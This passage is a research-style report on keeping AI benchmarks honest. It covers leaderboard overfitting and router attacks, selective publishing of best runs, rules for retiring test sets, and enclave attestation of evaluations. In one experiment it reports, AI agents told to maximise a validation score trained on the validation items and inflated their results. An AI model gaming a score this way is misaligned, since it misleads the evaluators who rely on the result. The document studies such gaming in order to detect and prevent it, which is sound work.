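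A fixed step can be hard to choose, so Blum and Hardt also describe a version that sets the step from the data. It publishes a new score only if the improvement is larger than its standard error. They tried this version on 1,785 submissions to a photo-quality contest on Kaggle, which runs machine-learning competitions. It had little effect on honest competitors, since only a few places among the top ten changed and the differences were not statistically significant.

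*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) describes an attack that badly biases the original Ladder's scores. It also shows that adding noise to the comparisons and the published scores makes the attack ineffective.

### Tests that report several scores

Many AI benchmarks report separate scores for mathematics, coding, safety and other criteria, and users weight them differently. Each weighting has its own record, so more systems can set one. Suppose the first of three systems has error rates of 10% on coding and 90% on translation, the second has 40% on both, and the third has 90% on coding and 10% on translation. The second system beats the first if both tasks count equally, and the third beats both if only translation counts. On a leaderboard with only the equally weighted average, the third system would not set a record, so a Ladder would not reveal its score.

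Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, calculated how much this matters in the worst case. They asked how many items an evaluator needs to report the best result so far accurately, for any weighting of the criteria, while developers submit *k* systems and react to earlier reports. They found two regimes:

- **Order log *k*.** If the number of criteria stays fixed as submissions increase, the number of items needed grows with the logarithm of *k*. Going from 1,000 submissions to a million doubles it.
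- **Order √*k*.** If the number of criteria is at least some constant times log *k*, the number of items needed grows with the square root of *k*. The same increase in submissions multiplies it by about 32.

Between the two regimes, the number of test items needed rises exponentially with the number of criteria. The second regime applies even if the evaluator reveals only which system is best under each weighting. These results describe growth rates, so an evaluator cannot use them to calculate how many items a particular test needs.

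Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks, using stored results. For each benchmark, they picked two models and built thousands of routers, programs that send each question to one of the two models at random. They submitted these routers and combined the successful ones by majority vote, as in the boosting attack. With single-score feedback, the attacker learned only when a submission set a new record for overall score. With multi-score feedback, the attacker saw a router's score on every task unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on every task and better on at least one.

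The researchers split each benchmark into a part that the attacker could use repeatedly and a held-out part. The score gap is the largest difference between the best score released on the reused part and the best score on the held-out part. In one trial in ten, the gap exceeded the figure given here. A false winner is a final router that beat every genuine model on the reused part but not on the held-out part.

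| Benchmark | Score gap, multi-score feedback | Score gap, single-score feedback | False winners, multi-score | False winners, single-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 6.4 points | 3.9 points | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 10.5 | 7.2 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 4.6 | 2.0 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 11.9 | 3.5 | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | 8.4 | 4.1 | 95.2% | 48.5% |

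No final router came first on the held-out part in any trial. Some of the score gap would have appeared without an attack, because the two parts contain different questions. The wrong rankings are more worrying than the gap, because a buyer relying on the leaderboard would have picked the wrong system almost every time. But the attacks took 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the other benchmarks, far more than most evaluators would allow. Allouah and Duchi do not establish how often ordinary development causes the same problem.

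On HELM Capabilities, requiring an improvement of at least half a point before releasing any scores reduced the false-winner rate from 93.2% to 66.8% with multi-score feedback, and from 56.0% to 8.4% with single-score feedback. Larger minimums reduced the rate further, but they can also hide real improvements.

### What happened to heavily used tests

Studies of ordinary use are much more reassuring. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. They followed the original image-collection procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was 3% to 15% lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set than on the original, and 11% to 14% lower for ImageNet, but the models ranked in almost the same order.

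Each point gained on an old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one, so the models with the best old scores had a larger lead on the new images. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old images, that lead should have shrunk. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that repeated use had not caused the drop in scores.

Kaggle competitions provide another check, because competitors see their scores on one part of the test set during a contest and the final ranking uses another part. Roelofs and colleagues compared the two in more than a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting, according to Bertran and colleagues. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) adds that the ranking shown during a contest predicted the final one remarkably well, even with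 thousands of teams.

Bertran and colleagues ran experiments with AI agents, which can try many more ideas than a human researcher. Agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus trained models on eight datasets, including census records, photographs and text. After each attempt, some agents saw their exact score on a hidden validation set, while others received only one bit of information, whether the attempt was a new best. On separate held-out data, the agents with one-bit feedback did as well as the others or slightly better on all eight datasets.

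In a second experiment, another model summarised the winning method in at most 32 tokens, and a new agent tried to reproduce the result from the summary and the training data. The new agent came within 5% of the original score or beat it in 38 of 41 cases. A summary that short cannot describe the quirks of thousands of validation items, so the original agents had evidently found methods that generalise.

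The result was different when the researchers gave agents the validation items and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one, often because the agents had trained on the validation items. New agents working from short summaries could not reproduce these gains. An evaluator could use the same approach to check a suspicious result, if the developer is willing to describe its method and repeating the training doesn't take too much compute.

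*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) compared choosing the best of 30 training settings by test score with choosing it by score on separate validation data, using 36,000 models trained on five benchmarks. Choosing by test score raised average scores by 0.1 to 2.8 points. When every type of model had this advantage, only two of 40 changed rank and the winner was always the same. But when one type had it and its rivals did not, 18 of 40 overtook a rival.

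### Why the theory and the evidence can both be right

The theory asks how much damage any possible developer could do, including one who submits thousands of random programs to extract the answers. The studies measure how much damage was done by people who mostly wanted systems that work. There are several explanations for why ordinary developers do so little harm:

- **They react mainly to clear improvements.** Blum and Hardt point out that a researcher who only checks whether a new system is well above the previous best is in effect using the Ladder.
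- **Their systems are similar.** Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, argue that similar models leave less room for luck. If two equally good systems differ in whether they get an item right on only 20 of 500 items, luck typically separates their scores by about 1 point. If their errors are independent and both solve half of the items, it separates them by about 3.
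- **Their methods are simple to describe.** Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, propose measuring how much information it takes to explain a model to an expert who knows nothing learned from the test. If a short description is enough, the model cannot depend on many details of the test items. The 32-token summaries support this explanation.

Test size also matters. Arora and Zhang note that machine-learning test sets typically have at least 10,000 items, which limits the error to 2 percentage points for a hundred systems chosen in advance. FrontierMath has 338 problems, and the first ARC-AGI test of OpenAI's o3 used 100 unpublished puzzles. ImageNet and Kaggle test sets have stayed reliable under repeated use, but this is weak evidence that tests as small as these would too.

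Allouah and Duchi's results weaken the first explanation for tests with many scores, because almost any change may be a clear improvement on something. Companies also have more to gain from a high ranking than most of the researchers who used ImageNet did. Even honest tuning sometimes does harm. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) found no harm in about 60% of the tuning runs they analysed. According to Bertran and colleagues, the harm in the other runs was usually mild but sometimes bad enough that the default settings would have worked better.

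### Publishing only the best result

A developer can also get an inflated score without learning anything from the test. It submits several versions of a system and publishes only the best result. If the versions are equally good and their errors are independent, the expected gain from luck is the standard error of one score multiplied by a number that depends on how many versions there are. For 27 versions, that number is about 2. On a 500-item test, a system with 50% accuracy has a standard error of 2.24 points, so the best of 27 gains about 4.5 points. The gains for other numbers of versions and items are:

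| Versions tested | 300 items | 500 items | 5,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 points | 1.9 points | 0.6 points |
| 10 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| 27 | 5.8 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 7.2 | 5.6 | 1.8 |

Versions of one system usually make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the gain. If they share three-quarters of the variance in their scores, the gain halves.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues examined this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into a rating for each model. It allowed some companies to test several versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. From January to March 2025, before the release of Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard and another 16 on the leaderboard for images. The researchers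 found no private versions from academic laboratories.

To show the effect of luck, the researchers submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy got a rating of 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. The margins of error were about 20 points, so a difference this size is unremarkable, but a company could have published the higher rating without disclosing the lower one. The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which got 1097 and 1059.

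*The Leaderboard Illusion* is less clear about how much a company can gain, reporting a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena, which runs the site, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the 100-point claim came from a simulation that used an arbitrarily chosen spread of scores and was not based on real Arena data. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, reports another simulation in which 50 identical versions received almost the same rating.

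The gain depends on the number of votes. In the experiment with identical copies, the margins of error were about 20 points, which means a standard error of about 10. With that standard error, the best of 27 identical versions would gain roughly 20 points by luck. Four times as many votes would halve that gain. A gain of 100 points would require real differences between the versions, and choosing a version that really is better does not make its rating misleading.

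LMArena made a similar point in its defence. The Decoder quotes its operators as saying that if private testing helps companies build models that people prefer, "that's a positive thing". This is fair if the company releases the version it tested, but Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that it does. The argument also does not justify offering private tests to only some companies. Several of Singh's colleagues on the study work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclosed this, and anyone can check the arithmetic of choosing the best of several results.

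### Rules for a hidden set

**The evaluator should limit each developer's total number of queries**, counting all its models and accounts, because teams in one company can share what they learn. The table of luck gains is a reasonable guide for setting the limit. On a 500-item test, ten runs can produce a gain of 3.4 points by luck, so an evaluator who wants a 3-point lead to reflect more than luck should allow only a few runs. Singh and colleagues suggest a limit of, for example, three private versions at a time, but a company could still test three new versions every week and reach 156 in a year. Developers who need more feedback can use the practice test.

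Evaluators can limit what developers learn about a hidden test set by rounding scores or withholding them. Kaggle's leaderboard used to round to five decimal places, which is too fine to hide anything. On a 300-item test, rounding to the nearest 3 points removes differences that are mostly noise. Rounding alone does not stop the boosting attack, because the developer can still see which programs scored clearly above 50%. Publishing only clear improvements, as the Ladder does, gives better protection. During development, the evaluator should also report only one overall score and save the task breakdown for the final result. Results for individual items should stay private until the set is retired, since a developer could use them to work out the answers.

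The evaluator should log every run, including failed runs and its own trials. Each entry should record the date, the exact version of the system, its settings, the score and what the evaluator told the developer. Singh and colleagues want every score published, with no right to withdraw it. At the least, the evaluator should publish the number of runs beside the result, because "74%, best of nine runs" is weaker evidence than "74%, only run".

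The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recommends keeping a test set in a "vault" until the end of the work. An evaluator with 600 items could split them at random, use 300 during development and lock away the other 300 for a single final test. Each developer then has to name its final system before anyone opens the second set. If five developers each name one, the formula for systems chosen in advance applies again, and all five scores are within about 9 points of their true values with 95% confidence.

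The evaluator can also use the final set to estimate how much reuse has inflated scores on the first set. Suppose a system scores 78% on the reused items and 66% on the final ones. Scores on two random halves of this size would rarely differ by more than 7 or 8 points by chance, so the reused score is probably too high. The evaluator should publish the 66%. Once developers have seen that score, the evaluator needs new items for the next round because the final set is no longer unused.

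## When to refresh, replace or retire a test set

A new test set costs money and breaks the comparison with earlier scores, so evaluators have good reasons to keep an old one in use. If they keep it too long, they publish rankings that no longer mean much. Several signals can prompt a decision, but none has only one explanation:

| Signal | What it may mean | What else could explain it | What to check |
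|---|---|---|---|
| The gap between public and unpublished scores narrows | The unpublished items have leaked | Systems have improved, especially on the harder items | Scores on items nobody has used |
| Scores jump on old items but not on new ones | Developers have trained on the old items or tuned to them | The new items are harder | Scores of a model older than both sets |
| A copy turns up online, or a model recites items | Some scores are too high | The systems could already solve the leaked items | How many items leaked, and when |
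| The best scores approach the maximum | Systems have mastered the task | The items have leaked | Scores on items nobody has used |
| Most remaining failures are on faulty items | Further gains reflect luck or exposure | The reviewers looked only at failures | A sample of passed items too |

### ARC Prize's gap rule

ARC Prize compares systems' scores on its public tasks with their scores on the semi-private tasks that it sends to developers' servers. Developers can train on the public tasks, so public scores are more likely to be inflated. Under ARC Prize's testing policy, a narrowing gap between the two scores can be a sign that the semi-private tasks have leaked or that developers have tuned to them.

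Suppose the public tasks are slightly easier, and a system scores 60% on them and 52% on the semi-private ones. A year later, a new system scores 62% and 60%. A leak could have narrowed the gap, but so could real progress on the kinds of puzzle that are more common in the semi-private set. If the new system instead scores 97% and 95%, the gap is just as small, but mainly because both scores are close to 100%.

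The rule also depends on which set is easier. The ARC-AGI-3 paper described the public games as easier than the hidden ones, but the current policy describes them as harder than the semi-private games. If a system scores 50% on the public games and 60% on the semi-private ones, a leak that raises the semi-private score to 70% widens the gap. Evaluators should therefore subtract the semi-private score from the public score, keep the sign, and watch for a fall. Here the difference falls from −10 to −20, and in the earlier example from 8 to 2.

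Comparisons between public and held-out scores are noisy when the test sets are small. ARC Prize accepts a new ARC-AGI-2 result from an outside team only if its public and semi-private scores are within 3 points of each other. But the semi-private set has 120 tasks, so a 50% score on it has a standard error of about 4.6 points. Chance alone would put an uncontaminated system's scores more than 3 points apart about half the time.

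### Saturation without a leak

FrontierMath Tier 4 became too easy for the best models in little more than a year. Epoch AI launched it on 11 July 2025 with 50 problems, mostly written by professors and postdoctoral researchers who drew on weeks of work in their own fields. The best score at the time was about 5%, according to an article in the Chinese outlet QbitAI, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026). The models tested by then had solved only three problems between them, and Epoch AI suggested on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

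In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the one problem that no earlier model had. Jay Pantone, who wrote the problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

The two scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed seven in June 2026. These changes explain only part of the rise. Even if a model at launch had solved all 12 faulty problems without getting credit for any of them, it would have solved at most 15 of the 41 private problems now in the tier, or 37%. OpenAI's exclusive access to part of FrontierMath cannot explain most of the rise either, since Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2%.

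Each private problem is worth about 2.4 points, so Astra's lead over Fable 5 is three problems, which could easily be luck. A better system could solve at most one more problem than Astra. Tier 4 can still show that a weaker model has not reached this level, but it cannot rank the leaders.

Repairing the set extended its useful life by about three months. According to henry, OpenAI found more errors than expected during testing, and Epoch AI then began the audit that led to the corrected version. The repair was still worthwhile, because without it nobody could have known how many of the remaining failures came from the models rather than from errors in the set.

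### Ways to renew a test

Evaluators can refresh a test set by continually adding new, dated items. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, reports that LiveBench, a language-model benchmark, updates its tasks monthly from recent information. LiveCodeBench collects dated problems from programming contests, so an evaluator can test a model only on problems newer than its training data. This protects well against copied items if the model's stated cutoff date is right and the problem is not a reworded old one. It does not prevent exhaustion. Allouah and Duchi's simulated attack also produced false winners on LiveBench.

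Filtering problems by date can also make scores hard to compare. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) says that for each future model, the organisation can exclude problems solved before the model's training cutoff and compare all models on the rest. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems in the official run and three others in extra attempts. Excluding those five would leave 63 problems, none of which Astra has solved. A later model of the same ability would probably score about 0% on them, because the filter removes the problems that AI can solve. Running Astra on the full set cost roughly $20,000, so retesting old models each time the set changes soon becomes expensive.

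ARC Prize instead releases a new version roughly every year. According to TBPN Digest (2025), which summarises interviews, ARC-AGI-1 was useful for about five years, and ARC-AGI-2 was expected at launch to last two. When ARC-AGI-3 appeared, only a year after ARC-AGI-2, The Decoder described both older versions as effectively saturated.

ARC-AGI-3 may not stay useful for a year. The best model scored 0.5% when the benchmark launched in March 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with software that carried forward only the notes the model saved. At the same reasoning setting, it scored 98.6% with software that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the benchmark with 99.9%, its best result with the second kind of software. Scores with the first kind could still rise substantially,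 so a retirement rule has to specify the software as well as the score. ARC Prize has already started work on version 4 and plans a fifth, according to TBPN Digest (2026).

New versions take a lot of work. For *ARC-AGI-3*, 486 people tried 414 candidate games, and the finished benchmark has 135. Participants received $115 to $140 per session, plus $5 for each game they solved. If each person came once, the session fees alone were between $56,000 and $68,000, and ARC Prize also paid for a game studio. Testing is expensive too. Runs of GPT-6 Astra at medium reasoning effort or higher cost between $17,000 and $48,000 each, although ARC Prize's policy sets a limit of $10,000 per run.

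An old version of a test set can still be useful for measuring other systems after some have mastered it. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the top score in the ARC-AGI-2 competition, where the winning programs can run offline, rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. ARC Prize would have missed this progress if it had dropped the set once commercial models mastered it. The organization announced in advance that 2026 would be the competition's last year on ARC-AGI-2.

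Another option is to write a large pool of items at the start, divide it at random, and use one part at a time. This takes more work at first, but scores on the different parts are easy to compare because the division is random. The unused parts don't protect against saturation, because a system that scores 97% on the first part will score about the same on the next. Unused items can also go out of date, or someone may publish their answers.

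When repair and replacement are no longer worthwhile, the evaluator can stop reporting scores, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. Retiring a test takes little work and lets outsiders see the private items, but it ends the series of scores unless the evaluator can link the old scores to those from a new test.

### Linking old and new scores

Suppose system A took last year's test and system B takes this year's. Each test has 300 items of its own, and 100 common items appear in both:

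| | The test's own 300 items | The 100 common items |
|---|---|---|
| System A, old test | 70% | 68% |
| System B, new test | 72% | 78% |

On their own items, the systems look almost equal. But B did 10 points better on the common items, so it should score about 80% on the old test's own items. It scored 72% on the new ones, which therefore seem to be 8 points harder. In general:

difficulty difference = (A's own-item score − A's common score) − (B's own-item score − B's common score)

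In this example, that is (70 − 68) − (72 − 78) = 8. The evaluator can add 8 points to a score on the new items to estimate the score on the old ones. This works only in the middle of the range, since a score of 95% would become 103%. Item response theory avoids this problem by estimating each system's ability and each item's difficulty together.

The common items are the most likely to have leaked because they have been in use longest. Suppose B would have scored 72% on them without a leak. The new items are then only 2 points harder, and B's score on the old scale should be 74% instead of 80%. Although the items leaked to only one developer, the mistake adds 6 points to every system's converted score. If system C, which never saw a leaked item, scores 70% on the new items, the evaluator reports 78% on the old scale instead of 72%.

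If only a few common items have leaked, the evaluator may notice that they have become much easier than the rest and drop them. This check fails if all the common items leaked together. Links based on so few results are also imprecise. If the four scores are independent, the 8-point estimate has a standard error of about 7 points, so the evaluator needs more common items and more systems.

A safer method is to run both test sets on several models that are older than either set, as with clean twins. If the models are open-weight, the evaluator can keep copies after their developers stop offering them. We would still learn little from comparing ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 this way, because the puzzles in the first test different skills from the games in the second.

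### Why a test needs new kinds of task

Developers can still learn which subjects a test covers when similar items replace the old ones. If a medical test always covers heart disease and diabetes but never drug interactions, developers will soon learn to work on the first two. Truong and colleagues, at Stanford and Harvard, model this as a game between an evaluator and a developer. In their model, a "task" can be a whole benchmark for one ability, and each task has a weight for how much it matters to society.

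If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer does best by working only on those. If the evaluator draws tasks at random from a hidden list, the developer has to prepare for everything it thinks might come up. This can include abilities the evaluator doesn't know how to test, as long as the developer is unaware that the evaluator can't test them. The developer's best strategy serves society better when its expectations about the test more closely match what matters to society.

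Repeated testing weakens this incentive, because each round reveals some of the hidden list. If the evaluator uses *k* tasks per round and there are *N* possible tasks, the limit on the harm after *t* rounds grows in proportion to

*kt* / (*kt* + *N*)

With 400 possible tasks, this fraction after ten rounds is 17% if each round uses 8 tasks and 44% if each uses 32. But using fewer tasks makes scores noisier. If a system's scores on different tasks have a standard deviation of 30 points, its average over 8 tasks has a standard error of about 11 points, compared with 5 for 32 tasks.

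The evaluator can restore the incentive by finding neglected abilities, for example through user complaints, and moving the test towards them. Fresh questions on the same subjects do not have this effect. If the evaluator shifts a tenth of the test's weight each round, what the developer has learned goes out of date after about ten rounds. The faster the evaluator corrects the test, the more tasks it can safely reveal, and so the less noise it has to accept.

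Truong and colleagues simulated 200 rounds with 400 tasks based on real results from 48 models. Without correction, the harm kept growing, and grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks, whereas with correction it rose and then fell. Because the developer was a mathematical rule, the simulation supports the logic of the model but does not show how companies behave.

Their formula for the best number of tasks is less useful. With 400 possible tasks, a one-tenth correction and a 30-point spread, it gives about two tasks per round. The standard error would then be 21 points, far too large for a ranking. The formula gives so few tasks because it adds variance to harm as if one unit of each were equally bad, and an evaluator has no reason to accept that weighting.

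Finding new tasks is also slow. Truong and colleagues note that HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds every year. A practical compromise is to publish a long list of abilities that the test may cover, draw some at random for each round, and add to the list regularly. Outsiders can then judge the list without developers being able to predict which abilities the next test will cover.

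### A rule to publish in advance

An evaluator who decides on the rules before seeing any scores cannot keep a set alive because a funder likes the ranking. Suppose the evaluator has 1,600 items and divides them at random into 600 for 2027, 600 for 2028 and two blocks of 200 for checks. It could publish this rule:

1. **1 February 2027.** The first set comes into use. The evaluator publishes hashes of all four parts and the software settings for official scores.
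2. **1 July 2027.** The evaluator runs the five leading systems on the first check block. If any system scores at least 8 points higher on the set in use, the evaluator repeats the comparison with the second block within 14 days. A second gap of at least 8 points means that it retires the set within 30 days. (At a score of 70%, chance alone produces gaps of up to about 7 points.)
3. **Whenever someone finds a leak.** The evaluator removes the leaked items and recalculates every score within 14 days. If more than 30 items have leaked, or nobody can tell how many, it retires the set immediately.
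4. **Whenever systems from two developers score above 95%.** The evaluator stops using the set to rank leading systems within 30 days. It commissions harder items, because the 2028 set comes from the same pool and would be just as easy.
5. **Whenever outside reviewers find that most of the leading system's failures are on faulty items.** The evaluator reviews the whole set, including items that systems passed, and publishes corrected scores under a new version number within 60 days.
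6. **1 November 2027 to 31 January 2028.** If the first set is still in use, the evaluator runs both annual sets on at least five systems, including two open-weight models older than either set, and then retires the first set whatever its scores.
7. **1 March 2028.** The evaluator publishes the retired items, answers and transcripts, along with the estimated difference in difficulty between the two sets and its margin of error.

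## What hardware attestations and training records can verify

Publishing a retired set lets outsiders check the items, but not what happened to them while they were secret. A developer who reports a score on a hidden test may make three claims about that period:

- It did not see the items during the test.
- The score came from the model and software it named.
- The items were never in the model's training data.

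Any of these can be true while the others are false. Even if Epoch AI had tested o3 on FrontierMath without showing OpenAI any of the prompts, people could still have doubted the score, because OpenAI already had most of the problems and solutions. The test also would not have shown what customers were getting, because OpenAI later released a different version.

Secure hardware can provide evidence about the test and about which model and software ran, but evidence about training has to come from the training run, which may have ended months before the evaluator contacted the developer.

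### A test that neither side can read

To test a closed model, either the evaluator sends the developer its prompts, or the developer hands over the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Double-blind evaluation avoids both. Each side sends its material in encrypted form to an enclave, a hardware-protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a procedure that works roughly as follows:

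1. The chip's manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. One side starts the enclave, usually on rented cloud computers. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special access. As the software loads, each layer computes a hash of the next one, and the chip signs a report that contains all the hashes. This report is the attestation.
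3. A hash identifies a program without showing what it does. The people who build the software therefore publish its source code and make the build reproducible, which means that anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file with an identical hash.
4. The developer and the evaluator each check the report for themselves. They check the signature and compare the hashes with the ones they expect. They also look for a random number that they have just sent, which shows that nobody is reusing an old report.
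5. The report includes a public key that the enclave created when it started. This lets each side set up an encrypted connection to that particular enclave. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator uploads the prompts and the test code.
6. Each side reviews the other's code. The enclave runs nothing until both have approved it.
7. The enclave runs the test, sends the result to whichever side the two have agreed on, and shuts down. The chip then destroys the key to the enclave's memory.

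The code review is necessary because an enclave protects its contents from the machine's operator, not from the programs inside it. The developer's code could copy every prompt to an outside server, and the evaluator's code could copy out the weights. Either side can black out parts of its code that may contain trade secrets. A tool checks that these hidden parts call only approved functions that cannot send data anywhere, such as adding two arrays of numbers. Reviewers should also check what the test releases, because a full set of replies could reveal most of the prompts' content, while a single score reveals little.

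Both sides still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which controls the signing keys and does not publish the source code for the lowest layers of software. Trask and colleagues point out that these layers are the same for every customer, so a cloud company cannot alter them to spy on one evaluator.

Enclaves have also had security flaws. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) mentions side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing, and attacks that deliberately cause hardware errors. Once researchers find a flaw, evaluators can refuse to use chips with the old firmware, but this does not protect prompts that someone has already extracted.

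### The 2026 pilot

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small trial in 2024 by Anthropic, the UK AI Safety Institute and OpenMined. OpenMined is a non-profit that develops PySyft, the software that coordinates the uploads and approvals. The trial used the public model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset, so there was nothing secret to protect. The process took 28 minutes, including 71 seconds to transfer the files and run the test. The participants spent the rest preparing and approving the computation.

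*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced a test in which both sides had material they wanted to protect. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on reserve prompts from MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute also tested the model with its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore.

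The AILuminate test ran on Google's cloud, in an enclave that combined an Intel processor with an NVIDIA H100, a chip for running AI models. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that the two evaluators could not see the weights and that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or replies. AVERI's staff themselves graded the AILuminate replies, so the attestation does not cover the grading.

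The technical report and the two announcements give neither scores nor the number of prompts the evaluators used, and the technical report gives two different version numbers for AILuminate, 1.0 and 1.4. The pilot shows that a large developer and outside evaluators were willing to put confidential material into an enclave, but it provides no evidence of how safely Gemini behaved. A useful next step would be to run public practice prompts in the enclave and through Google's ordinary service. If the two scores differed by more than chance would explain, the enclave version would probably not be a good guide to the one customers use.

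Trask and colleagues acknowledge three weaknesses in the set-up:

- **Uninspected code.** Rewriting Gemini's software to use only open-source components would have taken too much work, so AVERI could not inspect or restrict all of it. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- **Builds that outsiders cannot reproduce.** The source of the enclave's operating system is open, and Google publishes the expected hashes. But each build uses private signing keys, so nobody else can produce an identical file.
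- **Google's role in the checks.** Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

These weaknesses matter more together. The usual argument for enclaves is that a cloud company and a chip manufacturer have little reason to conspire against a customer. In this pilot, Google owned the model, ran the cloud, supplied the operating system and verified the report. An evaluator who worried that Google might deliberately read the prompts would still have had to trust Google to some extent. Running the enclave on another company's cloud and having an independent service verify the report would remove much of the need to trust Google.

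The pilot still protected the prompts better than a zero-data-retention agreement would have, because a leak would probably have required a hardware flaw or code that sent the prompts out.

Larger models will be harder to test this way. Flash Lite ran on a single H100, but the largest models need many chips working together. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* warns that the timing of messages between chips could then reveal information about the model. The extra computing seems minor, as Trask and colleagues cite an NVIDIA figure of less than 5%. They consider the legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle.

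### Linking a score to the model people use

An attestation can show that a particular program ran in an enclave, but a buyer also wants to know whether the model on sale is the one that was tested. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that developers may have an incentive to swap versions. For example, a developer could submit a very cautious model for a safety test and sell a less cautious one. Trask and colleagues do not describe a published hash of Gemini's weights that customers could use to rule this out.

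Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose a way to link a test result to the model that customers later use. The test runs in a hardware enclave, which computes hashes of the model's weights, the test code and the test items. The chip signs a statement linking these hashes to the result, and the statement goes into a public log. When customers use the model, it runs in another enclave, which compares the weights with the hash in the log and stops if they differ. Customers can each get a signed statement linking the answer they received to the tested model and its score.

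Changing a single weight changes the hash, so a developer could not substitute another model without causing a mismatch. But a system's behaviour also depends on the software around the model, including its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before each conversation), so the attestation needs to cover these too. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service whose public attestation policy specifies the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt.

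Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with Llama 3.1 8B and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. They used Amazon enclaves, which run on ordinary processors. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on a chip designed for AI, and was about 110 times slower. The same work cost $2.61 on an ordinary processor without an enclave, so the change of processor raised the cost about 22-fold and the enclave slightly more than doubled it again. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version for AI chips could reduce the overhead to about five times the normal cost.

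Fitting the model into the enclave also required compressing it. The compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed one, which also had room for longer texts. An enclave can certify that the compressed model came from the original, but this does not make the compressed model's score a reliable estimate of the original's.

Evaluators who do not want to rely on one hardware company can repeat the test in enclaves from several. Someone faking a result would then have to defeat more than one manufacturer's hardware. But this also puts the weights and prompts in several enclaves, and a flaw in any of them could leak both.

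### Checking what went into training

An enclave can keep the evaluator's prompts secret during a test, but those items may already have been in the training data. Dates can sometimes rule this out. If a developer publishes a hash of its final weights on 1 March and the evaluator writes the items in April, the model cannot have trained on those items. During the test, an enclave can confirm that the weights match the hash. But readers have to trust the evaluator about when it wrote the items, and the answers may come from older public material. The evaluator also needs new items for every new model.

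For older items, the evaluator needs evidence about the training itself. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, call this problem Proof-of-Training-Data. In their scheme, the developer gives a verifier a transcript of the training run, with the data, the code, the settings and the checkpoints saved along the way. The verifier could repeat the whole run, but this would cost as much as the original training, so Choi and colleagues propose cheaper checks:

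- **Recent memory.** A model is usually best at predicting a piece of text just after training on it. If the transcript says that the model trained on certain documents between checkpoints 6 and 7, it should get noticeably better at predicting them between those checkpoints.
- **A fixed order.** The developer must derive the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing one character produces a completely different order, so it is very hard to invent an innocent dataset that would have led to the same model.
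- **Partial retraining.** The verifier repeats a few suspicious stretches of training and checks that the resulting weights are close to the reported ones.

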